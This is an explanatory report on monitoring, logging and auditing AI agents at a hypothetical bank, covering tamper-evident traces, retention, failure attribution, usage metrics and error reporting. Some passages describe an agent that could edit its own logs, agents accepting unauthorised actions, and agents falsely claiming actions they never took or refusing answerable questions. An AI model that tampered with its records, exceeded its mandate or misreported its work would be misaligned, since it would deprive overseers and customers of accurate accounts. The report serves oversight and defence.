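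Suppose the refund agent writes that the customer was abroad when the charge occurred. A reviewer can compare this with the transactions in the retrieval span. If they show a purchase near the customer's home ten minutes earlier, the explanation fails. It is still useful because it gives the reviewer a claim to check. Ren and colleagues would allow a readable account of a decision as long as every statement in it cites its supporting record.

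Rerunning the case gives stronger evidence, but an agent can give a different answer even when nothing has changed. Khatchadourian, whose study the survey also covers, reran tool-using agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most capable models gave repeatable results 50–96% of the time. Some smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20–42% accurate, so repeatability is not a sign of quality. If the refund agent normally repeats its decision 80% of the time, a single rerun has a 20% chance of differing when nothing has changed. If the reruns are independent, three in a row would all differ from the original decision by chance only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), which would justify looking for a changed model or input.

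Outside confirmation, though ranked highest, settles only some questions. The card network can confirm that Aldermere refunded $340 at 10:41, but not whether the charge was fraudulent.

### Who can alter the records

Aldermere's payments team administers the platform that stores the refund agent's traces. Someone on the team could edit or delete the trace of an embarrassing refund, and an agent with access to its own logs might do the same. Ren and colleagues treat any record the agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) lists the lack of signed action logs and tamper-evident trails among the gaps in current AI governance, because without them it is hard to trace the cause of a harmful action.

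The usual remedy is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a record. Changing even one digit of the record changes the fingerprint. In *TRACCIA*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their own company that adds such fingerprints to OpenTelemetry traces and matches the results to articles of the EU's AI Act.

The protection improves if the fingerprints form a chain. The software calculates the tool call's fingerprint from the tool call and the fingerprint of the model call before it, and so on through the log. If somebody later changes $340 to $240, the fingerprints from that span onwards no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so Aldermere should copy the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a store that only internal audit controls. With 20,000 runs in an eight-hour day and a copy every five minutes, somebody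 could alter only the records of the latest 200 or so runs without detection.

A hash can't show whether a record was true when the software wrote it. It also can't reveal runs that the software never logged, and leaving a run out is the easier way to hide something. To find missing runs, the bank needs to compare totals. If the payment system made 250 refunds with the agent's credential on Monday and the traces contain 244, six runs are missing. The survey also cites a proposal by Figuera in which the system that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it, so that a record would survive even if the agent's own logs did not.

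Approvals need similar care, because a record that "an employee approved" could apply to a different amount. Gong, Samawi and Medda, also in the survey, tested a design in which an agent can only propose an action. Separate software checks the mandate and approvals, then issues a single-use token for that exact trade. The design accepted none of 36 unauthorised actions and all eight valid ones, while an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36. These are small tests of a mechanism, but the principle is easy to copy. Aldermere's approval should name the case, the card and the $340, and the payment system should reject the approval if any of these differ.

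### How sampling loses the runs that matter

Engineers often keep a random sample of traces, which is enough to tell whether a system is slow but works badly for detecting rare harm. If a bank keeps 1% of traces and ten harmful runs occur in a month, the chance of keeping at least one of them is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). To raise that chance to 95%, the bank would have to keep about 26% of all traces. It would still keep fewer than three of the ten harmful runs on average, and it would need all ten to find every customer it owes money.

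Sampling leaves fewer complete records when agents work in a chain. If each of the three agents on a card dispute independently keeps a random 10% of its runs, only one dispute in a thousand will have a complete record. The bank should decide whether to keep the records once, when the dispute arrives, and pass that decision along with the case.

Storing fewer records saves little money. A bank with 10,000 runs a day, 20 spans per run and 5 KB per span produces 1 GB a day, or 365 GB a year. At an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte a month, storing a year's records costs about $11 a month. Fast, searchable storage costs more, but even at a hundred times that price it would cost about $1,100 a month.

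Long prompts can make this estimate too low, because many agents send the whole conversation to the model at every step. If a run has 20 model calls and each adds 5 KB to the conversation, the calls contain 1,050 KB in total instead of 100 KB, and the bank produces 10.5 GB a day. The bank can avoid most of this by storing each message once and referencing it from the spans.

Some firms wait until a run ends to decide whether to keep its trace, so that they can save the trace of every run with an error, a payment or a human override. This is much better than keeping a random sample. However, a bank's agent may charge a wrong overdraft fee without producing an error, and the customer may complain two months after the bank has deleted the trace. For agents that can do serious harm, the bank should keep every trace.

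### Retention by risk tier

Aldermere's 60 high-tier agents account for 3,000 of its 20,000 daily runs, if all its agents are equally busy. Suppose 140 agents are in the medium tier and 200 in the low tier, each run takes up 100 KB, and 10 KB of that is metadata, such as times, identifiers and tool names. The bank could set these rules:

| Tier | Runs a day | What the bank keeps | Storage at full size |
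|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,000 | Every run in full for three years | 225 GB |
| Medium | 7,000 | Every run in full for one year | 175 GB |
| Low | 10,000 | Metadata for every run for one year; content for 5% of runs for 60 working days | 28 GB |

The total is 428 GB, compared with 1,500 GB for keeping everything for three years. Storage is cheap, so the better reason to delete low-tier content early is that it contains personal data the bank has little use for. The retention periods are invented. A real bank would start from its legal minimums and then consider how long each kind of harm takes to discover. Once a complaint or investigation begins, the bank should suspend deletion for the runs involved.

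To apply these rules, software needs the agent's tier when a run starts. For tool calls, the only field that OpenTelemetry recommends making available at the start for sampling decisions is the operation type, so Aldermere would have to add the agent's identifier and tier itself. An agent with no tier is probably unregistered, and the bank should keep all records of what it does until someone classifies it.

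### Personal data in prompts

A customer may mention an illness, a divorce or a card number in a complaint, and these details enter the prompt. The simplest protection is to mask them before storage. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for this through a hook, a piece of software that can change content and upload it elsewhere. The hook should run whether or not the system keeps the trace, so a bank could store the content of every model call even if it keeps only a sample of the spans.

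Masking can also destroy evidence. If the refund agent confused two customers with similar names, a trace with both names blacked out won't show the mistake. Replacing each name with a consistent substitute, such as "customer 4471", keeps the two apart. The bank can store the list linking substitutes to names separately and open it only for an investigation. Free text is harder to mask, since the events it describes can be enough to identify a customer.

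Deleting a customer's message would break the chain of fingerprints and look like tampering. The bank can avoid this by building the chain from a fingerprint of the message instead of the message itself, so that it can later delete the message without breaking the chain. Something short, like a card number, is easy to work out from its fingerprint by trying every possibility. The software should therefore add a random value to the message before fingerprinting it, and delete that value along with the message.

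### One store or several

A central store would let Aldermere's risk team follow a dispute from retail banking to payments with one search. It would also put the complaints, transactions and internal papers of five business lines in one place, where a single stolen password could expose them. If each business line keeps its own store, a leak would expose less, but the risk team has to ask the line it is investigating for the evidence.

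A split arrangement seems best for most banks. The metadata and fingerprints go to a central index as each run happens, while the business line keeps the content in a store where it can't delete records early. The risk team can see immediately that RB-0147 paid $340 at 10:41, and opens the complaint only when it has a reason. The bank should log all access to the content, including the risk team's.

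The arrangement depends on a common format and on one trace identifier that is passed on at every handover. Otherwise the dispute will appear as three unrelated runs. Wang says the conventions for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, include a way to pass the identifier along, but warns that software may not produce the records they describe. Aldermere should test a handover between each pair of platforms before it relies on the index.

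### Agents that expose little

The 60 agents inside Aldermere's bought software run on suppliers' systems, so the bank sees only what the suppliers choose to export. Monitoring data is currently easier to get from coding agents. OpenTelemetry reports that GitHub's Copilot in the VS Code editor emits traces, metrics and events, and that OpenAI's Codex exports logs and metrics. Anthropic's Claude Code also exports logs and metrics, with traces in beta. Somebody still has to switch these exports on and send the data to the bank.

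When a supplier exports no records of what its agent does, the bank can record the agent's actions in its own systems. If an agent inside the customer database closes 300 cases overnight, for example, the bank's systems may show which records changed, when, and under which credential, even if the prompt and the model remain hidden. These records are good evidence of what the agent did, often better than the agent's own log, because neither the agent nor its supplier controls them, but they show almost nothing about why the agent did it. That may be enough for a low-tier agent. An agent that makes decisions about customers should not have a high-tier permission if nobody can reconstruct those decisions, so the bank should either require the missing records in the contract or limit the agent to writing drafts.

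### Locating a failure

Even with good traces, a reviewer has to find the step where a run went wrong. The Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, was an early test of whether software could do this. It has 184 failed runs, 126 from the CaptainAgent system and 58 from Magentic-One, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). People marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run. The best method at the time identified the right agent in about half the runs and the right step in about one in seven.

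The two scores differ partly because one agent may act many times in a run. A method can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. For a bank, the step usually matters more, because knowing that the refund agent caused a wrong refund is little help in finding the mistake if that agent read four documents and called its model nine times.

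Methods have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from one step to later ones, and reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares. Step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy for all the methods.

*DeFA* (2026) gives partial credit by also counting answers within one or three steps of the error. This is reasonable because a reviewer can read a few neighbouring spans, but the scores should be compared with random guessing. In a run of 20 steps, a random guess is within three steps of the error about 32% of the time.

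Who&When Pro, by Liu and colleagues, is far larger than Who&When. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Liu and colleagues took successful runs, planted an error in each and kept the runs that then failed. They therefore know where each error is, whereas the labels in Who&When depend on people's judgement.

Planted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, planting the error also removed the agent's reasoning from every later step. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. In AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on the planted ones. It did worse on the natural errors, which are the kind a bank will have. Aldermere should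 ask any vendor of a tool for locating agent errors for results on natural failures, and preferably test the tool on a few dozen of Aldermere's own.

The benchmarks have two other limits. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro starts from runs already known to have failed. A tool that does well on it may be poor at noticing a failure among thousands of normal runs without raising many false alarms. The benchmarks also look for the error within the failed run, so they don't test whether a tool can trace a failure to an earlier run, as the Nvidia example requires. The bank needs to link each stored belief to its source and to every later decision that used it.

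The records may not contain enough information to show where a failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), by Zhu and Pu, tests whether telemetry that is good enough to detect a failure is also good enough to locate its origin. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, telemetry that follows current conventions is much better for detecting failures than for locating their origins. Some benchmarks supply more information, such as TraceElephant, which includes the context that the agent saw at each step. The reviewer of the refund would need that context to spot an outdated policy.

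Zhu and Pu also treat a case as unanswerable when the visible records fit more than one cause. A tool for banks should be able to return "unanswerable" too. If a wrong refund could have come from either an old policy or a misread transaction, and the trace doesn't show which, the team may rely on a confident guess and fix the wrong thing. A list of unanswerable cases would also be useful, because each one points to a field that Aldermere should start recording.

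## Measuring how agents are used

A trace can show why one refund was wrong. The central risk function also needs to know how many refunds the agents pay, how many of those an employee approved, and whether either number is changing. It therefore has to count across traces and choose a suitable denominator for each count.

### Measures and denominators

In Microsoft's *Your AI steering committee's 2026 checklist*, "agent analytics" covers performance, usage patterns and costs. A risk function also needs to know how often people approve, change or stop what the agents do.

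| Measure | What to divide by what | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents | Agents with a run in the past 90 days / live agents in the inventory | Dormant agents that keep their permissions |
| Active users | People who started a run this month / people with access | Access that hardly anyone needs |
| Runs | Runs for each purpose / all runs of that agent | Use outside the approved purpose |
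| Actions by type and value | Agents' refunds / all the bank's refunds, by number and by amount | How much of an activity has moved to agents |
| Human approval | Actions a person approved / actions that needed approval | Actions that bypassed a control |
| Overrides | Outputs a person rejected or changed / outputs a person reviewed | Worse output, or stricter reviewers |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Runs that ended in an error or without a result / runs started | Broken tools, or users who gave up |
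| Cost | Spending / completed runs | Agents stuck in loops |
| Supplier dependence | High-tier agents on one supplier's models / all high-tier agents | How far one outage or update could spread |

The choice of denominator can hide a failed control. On one day, Aldermere's credit card refund agent pays 250 refunds. Fifty exceed its $200 limit and need an employee's approval, but the logs contain only 48 approvals, so two refunds went out without one. Employees approved 96% of the refunds that required approval, but 19% of all refunds. If refunds within the limit average $60 and those above it average $400, employees approved 60% of the money refunded. All three percentages are correct, but only the first shows that required approvals were missing.

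Override rates are easy to understate. If employees review 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 outputs and change 50, the override rate is 5%. Dividing by all 10,000 gives 0.5%, which wrongly assumes that the 9,000 unreviewed outputs were correct.

Some suppliers don't provide the data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products, 12 of which offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit. The bank should report figures for such agents as unknown, not as zero.

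### Adoption figures serve another purpose

Business lines often collect their own usage figures to show that their spending on AI is paying off. Alexander and Xiao point out that banks have no clear way to measure that return, which may tempt a business line to report activity instead. The business line then presents as success what the risk function sees mainly as more exposure.

Adoption targets can also distort usage data. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short. Of the employees who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. About 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

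The company later halved the target at different times in different branches, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. An adoption dashboard would have recorded the change as a decline, even though monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

Padding of this kind would also make an agent look more reliable. If 31% of its runs were padding that nobody overrode, an override rate of 3% on genuine runs would appear as about 2.1%. The central team should therefore ask whether a business line has a usage target before interpreting its figures.

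Even accurate adoption figures can fail to separate how many people use a system from how much each person uses it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. It measures reach by weekly active users per employee, and volume by messages and output tokens per employee. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that were already customers at the start. If ten loan officers at Aldermere went from 20 runs a day each to 80, the bank's exposure would grow fourfold with no new users.

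### Dormant agents, shared suppliers and hurried approvals

Dormant agents are the easiest of these problems to find. If 40 of Aldermere's 400 registered agents haven't run for 90 days and nine of them can still send payments, the bank has nine unused credentials that a thief could exploit. It can suspend them and see whether anyone complains. The cut-off for dormancy should depend on the agent's schedule, since an agent that prepares annual tax statements will be idle for most of the year.

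A bank's measured dependence on a supplier varies with which agents it counts. One supplier's models might power 240 of the 400 agents, or 60%, but 54 of the 60 in the high tier, or 90%. The second figure is a better guide to the damage an outage would do. Agents whose vendors haven't disclosed the model belong in a separate group, because some may well use that supplier's models.

Approvals are harder to interpret. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% blocked it. The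 share was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers also weren't working on real projects, so bank employees who handle customers' money might do better. The decline over a session is plausible, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners monitored agents depended on how risky the task felt, how far they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were.

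Aldermere could set a minimum plausible reading time for each type of case, say 45 seconds for a refund, and report the share of approvals that were made in less time. It could also compare rejection rates early and late in a shift. Neither measure proves that employees reviewed cases carefully, since an employee can leave a case open during a phone call.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully may not review the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running privileged commands, without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent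 all developers. Still, Aldermere shouldn't treat a good code review process as evidence that someone is monitoring what its 50 coding agents do as they write the code.

### How much autonomy users grant

Two people can give the same agent very different amounts of freedom. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The rest of the variation had other causes, including measurement error. A single autonomy value in the inventory would hide these differences, so the bank should also record how often each agent runs with approvals switched off.

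Users also change their habits as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction. Either way, a falling approval rate doesn't necessarily mean weaker oversight, so the bank should report interruptions alongside it.

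Anthropic also analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that other organisations had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, because the automated classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If each of Aldermere's 20,000 daily runs made ten tool calls, even that small share would mean 1,600 irreversible actions a day. Almost half of the sample was software engineering, so a bank's share could be quite different.

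Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The bank should therefore report both the typical and the longest run lengths for its agents.

### When the total improves and every part gets worse

A total can even move in the opposite direction to all of its parts. Suppose one of Aldermere's lending agents handles both simple tasks, such as checking that a form is complete, and complex ones, such as assessing irregular income, and employees review everything it produces.

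| | Simple tasks | Overrides | Complex tasks | Overrides | All tasks | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) |
| Month two | 18,000 | 270 (1.5%) | 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 20,000 | 510 (2.55%) |

The overall override rate fell from 2.8% to 2.55%, even though the rate for each kind of task rose. This happened because simple tasks, which employees rarely override, grew from 80% of the work to 90%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A committee that saw only the overall rate might relax its controls on an agent that was getting worse.

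The bank can correct for the change in task mix by applying month two's override rates to month one's mix. That gives 120 overrides on simple tasks and 240 on complex ones, or 360 in 10,000, so the adjusted rate rose from 2.8% to 3.6%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase on simple tasks. The evidence is weaker for complex tasks, where chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

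Separate rates for simple and complex tasks can also mislead if the definitions change. Suppose the business line relabels 500 of month one's easier complex tasks as simple, and employees had overridden 25 of them. The override rate rises to 1.2% for simple tasks and 11.7% for complex tasks, although the work and every decision are the same as before. The central team should therefore keep each group's definition the same from month to month, and recalculate earlier months whenever a definition does change.

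Stricter reviewers would also raise both rates. The bank can check for this by asking month two's reviewers to review a sample of month one's outputs without seeing the original decisions.

### Grouping runs by purpose

These comparisons need a label for every run, and six people can't read 20,000 runs a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a way for software to do it, which Anthropic uses on conversations with its Claude models:

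1. A language model summarises what each conversation was for and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together and discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Another check removes any group whose description contains private information.
5. The software arranges the remaining groups into broad categories that an analyst can explore.

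In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system identified the right category 94% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, Aldermere could classify a day's runs for about $10, although long agent runs would cost more than chats.

A firm can instead sort conversations into a fixed list of categories. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) does this for about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace chat assistant, using work activities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and tasks. A fixed list lets a firm compare one month with the next, while open grouping can find uses nobody expected. Aldermere could use the approved purposes in its inventory as the fixed list, then apply open grouping to the runs that match none of them. A group called "drafting replies to complaints" under an agent approved for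 internal research would be a reason to call the agent's owner.

The bank should do this classification itself, because suppliers' charts may not be comparable. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all mapped conversations to O\*NET, but at different levels of detail. The bank should also check a sample by hand. Gong and colleagues had three people label 1,000 queries and compared the majority label with their classifier's. Agreement was 0.815, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

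When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly legitimate runs. Suppose 100 of Aldermere's 20,000 daily runs fall outside the approved purpose, and the classifier is right about 94% of these runs and 94% of the legitimate ones. It will flag 94 of the 100, but also 1,194 legitimate runs, so only about 7% of its flags will be right. The firm can use the flags to choose which runs to sample, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to accuse anyone of misuse.

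The rule that discards small groups makes the problem worse, because one employee's misuse of an agent will never form a large group. The text of a run also does not always show its purpose. If an employee asks an agent to summarise a neighbour's account, the run looks like ordinary customer service. To catch such cases, the bank needs rules based on actions, such as an alert when someone views an account that has no open case.

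### What a study of 177,000 agent tools found

Software can also classify the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 public tools that connect to agents through the MCP standard and were created between November 2024 and February 2026. The work is part of a collaboration between the Bank of England and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Stein works. One aim was to give financial authorities early signs of agents making payments.

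Stein collected the tools from 19,388 servers, programs that each offer agents one or more tools. A language model sorted the tools by kind of work and by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Human experts agreed with the model 81% of the time on the second classification, and 72% of the time on whether a server gave access to an open environment such as the web. Stein used download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers, as a proxy for use.

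Software and IT tools made up 67% of the total, and servers that mainly offered such tools accounted for 90% of downloads. Action tools, which change something, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. The number of servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, but high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than expected from the general pattern.

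A reader can learn little about any particular firm from these figures. Each download counts as one installation, which might be used a million times or never, and a firm that keeps its own copy may download a tool once for thousands of employees. Stein also has to assume that each installation uses every tool on the server, so an agent that only checks a calendar counts as a user of the tool that deletes appointments. 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads from one of the two sources, so a few wrong labels could shift the totals.

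The study also leaves out private tools, which most banks probably use to connect agents to their payment systems. A general-purpose tool such as a web browser doesn't show what an agent is doing, since the agent could use it to read the news or submit a loan application. For precise information about particular users, Stein recommends surveys, interviews and usage data from the companies that provide models and agents.

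Aldermere can answer many of these questions from its own traces. It could track whether the share of calls that change something is growing. It could also use Stein's scale for payment tools, which goes from no payment function to viewing payments, then requesting them, then making them through a third party, and finally paying directly.

### The objection that this is surveillance of staff

Data on how agents are used also reveals how individual employees work. Aldermere's logs would show who started work late, who asked the agent basic questions and who approved a refund in four seconds. Gong and colleagues had the full text and time of every query, linked to personnel records and, for some employees, to individual sales. They used the linked data for research, but a manager could use it to rank staff. Employees who expect to be ranked may move their work to personal accounts, where the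 bank can't see it.

Researchers who work with such data use several safeguards. Chatterji and colleagues used de-identified records, published only aggregate results and had software classify the messages so that no researcher read them. Tamkin and colleagues set minimum group sizes and repeatedly remove private details. These measures reduce the risk, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries of this kind can still leak personal information.

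Another drawback of aggregation is that a bank sometimes needs to know who approved a payment. Aldermere could handle this in two stages. Routine reports would cover only teams of, say, ten or more, with smaller teams merged into others. The central team could look up a name only after a defined event, such as a refund without a required approval, and only with a second person's agreement. The bank would tell employees in advance what it collects and bar managers from using the data in appraisals. To help enforce that ban, someone outside the business lines should hold the list that links records to names.

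The bank can also collect less data about its employees. Of the nine measures in the table above, only active users, approvals and overrides depend on what individual employees did. Aldermere can find its dormant payment agents and its dependence on one supplier without identifying any users.

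## Collecting reports of hallucinations and other errors

An agent's answer may be wrong even if usage figures show that nobody overrode it. A bank can find wrong answers through reports from users, expert review of a random sample of answers, and automated checks. It needs all three, because each misses errors that another can find.

### Five kinds of error

A bank needs to hear about other errors as well as hallucinations. An agent can harm a customer without stating anything false, by leaving something out or taking the wrong action. A button labelled "Report a hallucination" would probably attract few reports of those errors.

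| Error | Example | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The agent tells a student that the bank waives overdraft fees for students, which it doesn't | The bank's fee schedule |
| Wrong citation | The agent supports a lending decision with a section of the credit policy that covers something else | The cited section |
| Omission | A summary of a complaint leaves out that the customer has lost their job | The full complaint |
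| Wrong action | A client asks for 234,000 shares, and the agent orders $234,000 worth | The client's message and the order |
| False claim of having acted | The agent tells a customer it has refunded $60, but it never called the payment tool | The tool calls in the trace |

The share order is a hypothetical case from *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025). At a share price of $400, the client would receive 585 shares.

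Omissions may be more common than hallucinations. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research on AI-written clinical notes, in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences and found hallucination rates of about 1.5% and omission rates of about 3.5%. Omissions are also harder to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. An employee who reads only the summary of a complaint can't tell what it left out.

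*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the university KAIST and the Korean bank KakaoBank, also counts it as an error when an agent refuses to answer even though its sources contain the answer. Customers are unlikely to report this because the refusal looks like caution.

Ordinary system monitoring does not register these errors as faults. It checks whether the agent replied in time, whether its tool calls succeeded and whether any software crashed. An order for the wrong number of shares is still a valid order, so the trading system accepts it. Wrong statements can also look normal to a reader. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) notes that hallucinations in finance may have plausible numbers and the right style.

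Better agents may make this problem worse. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets. Some errors were simple, such as recording a payroll tax payment as money coming in, or including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. Others came from misreading the task, which can still produce a spreadsheet that calculates correctly, or from lacking professional judgment. These two causes accounted for 85% of failed attempts among the strongest agents, compared with 52% among the weaker ones.

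False claims of having acted are the easiest of the five to catch automatically. Software can look for messages in which an agent says it has issued a refund, made a transfer or closed a case, then check whether the same run contains a successful call to the right tool.

### Following one report through the channel

Suppose Aldermere raises its overdraft fee from $15 to $25, but its retail agent keeps quoting $15 from an outdated document. A contact-centre employee notices the error and presses a report button next to the answer.

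The button should attach the trace automatically, so the employee doesn't have to describe what happened. It should also save the agent's configuration at that moment, because the team may change it the next day. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists what identifies a deployed agent: its model and version, policy settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, owner, and when this configuration was in force. Aldermere can copy most of these from the inventory and the trace. Customers who receive answers by email or phone need a reference number to quote instead of a button.

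The employee then picks an error code. A thumbs-down alone gives the agent's owner little information, and *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes such ratings as noisy, sparse and skewed towards simple approval or rejection. In hospitals, the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has physicians sort errors into seven fixed categories on a single form. Aldermere could also use seven: the five errors above, wrongful refusal and "other". The employee could use an optional line to write what the agent should have said or done. A longer form would make each report more detailed but would probably reduce the number of reports.

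Someone other than the agent's owner should then set the severity. The first overdraft report looks minor because one customer was told a fee that was $10 too low. The person doing the triage should also ask how many other customers could have received the same answer and whether the agent is still giving it.

| Severity | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent is sending payments to the wrong accounts | Stop the agent within an hour |
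| High | The agent is giving many customers a wrong fee | Block the answer the same day; find the cause within five working days |
| Low | The agent put a wrong date in internal meeting notes | Correct it within 20 working days |

The report goes to the owner named in the inventory, with the deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the report passes to the deputy and then to the central team. Serious cases also go to senior managers, as a later section explains.

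A closed report needs a reason, such as "fixed", "duplicate" or "not an error", because a plain "resolve" button can mislead. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public service that writes AI comments on research papers marked 24% of the comments they liked as resolved, and 41% of those they disliked. Some probably used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. If Aldermere's owners did the same, the bank would count rejected reports as fixed.

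The employee who reported the fee should hear what the bank found. Someone who reports three errors and never gets a reply will probably not report a fourth. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults and found that people reacted well to statements that they could give feedback and that it would help improve the AI. The survey didn't measure whether anyone then reported more errors.

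Next, the bank has to find the other affected customers. Suppose it searches the traces since the fee changed and finds 310 answers about overdraft fees, 90 of which gave the old figure. Twelve of those 90 customers have complained, so the bank has 78 more to contact. It also removes the outdated document, asks the agent the same question, and adds that question to the agent's regular tests.

A bank may be held responsible when its AI agent misstates a fee, even if the correct fee was on its website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its site.

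The reporting channel needs a link to the complaints system, because a customer who complains by phone won't press the report button. A complaint record could include a field for the agent's trace. Since the customer may not know that an agent was involved, software could fill in the field by searching for agent runs that involved the same customer in the previous 60 days.

This only works if staff record every complaint. BusinessNow.mt's *MFSA flags governance and transparency gaps in complaints handling across financial services* reports that Malta's regulator found banks that had left some complaints out of their registers, particularly those that staff resolved at first contact. Staff also resolved Aldermere's 12 overdraft complaints at first contact. The regulator, MFSA (2026), expects complaints registers to be complete enough to help find root causes. In a speech published by Mondo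 Visione, MAS similarly warned against treating complaints in isolation, based on its inspections of banks and insurers in Singapore.

### Why report counts are not error rates

The number of reports depends on how many errors the agents make, how many of those errors people notice, and how many of the noticed errors they report. In the example below, agents give 100,000 answers a month.

| | Month one | Month two |
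|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 (2%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Errors that users notice | 600 (30%) | 600 (15%) |
| Errors that users report | 30 (5% of those noticed) | 30 (5% of those noticed) |

The number of errors doubled, but the number of reports stayed at 30. This could happen if the new errors were more plausible, or if users had come to trust the agent and stopped checking its answers. Dividing reports by answers gives an apparent error rate of 0.03% in both months. The true rate was 67 times as high in month one and 133 times as high in month two.

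Reports can also rise when errors have not. If a training session raises the share of noticed errors that staff report from 5% to 10%, month one would produce 60 reports instead of 30 from the same 2,000 errors. A business line with a target to reduce reports could meet it most easily by hiding the report button. Unframe's *AI Risk Management* (2026) says that users stop complaining about a tool once they stop trusting it. Unframe sells AI software and gives no data for this claim, but the possibility is a good reason to compare report counts with usage. If reports and runs both fall by half, users may be giving up on the agent.

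Measured reporting rates are very low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), but their next message was negative in tone after about 7% of turns. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on an answer that drew a negative message, the developers would have rated only about 8% of those answers. The 5% in the table is therefore plausible, although tone is an imperfect sign of error, since a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one.

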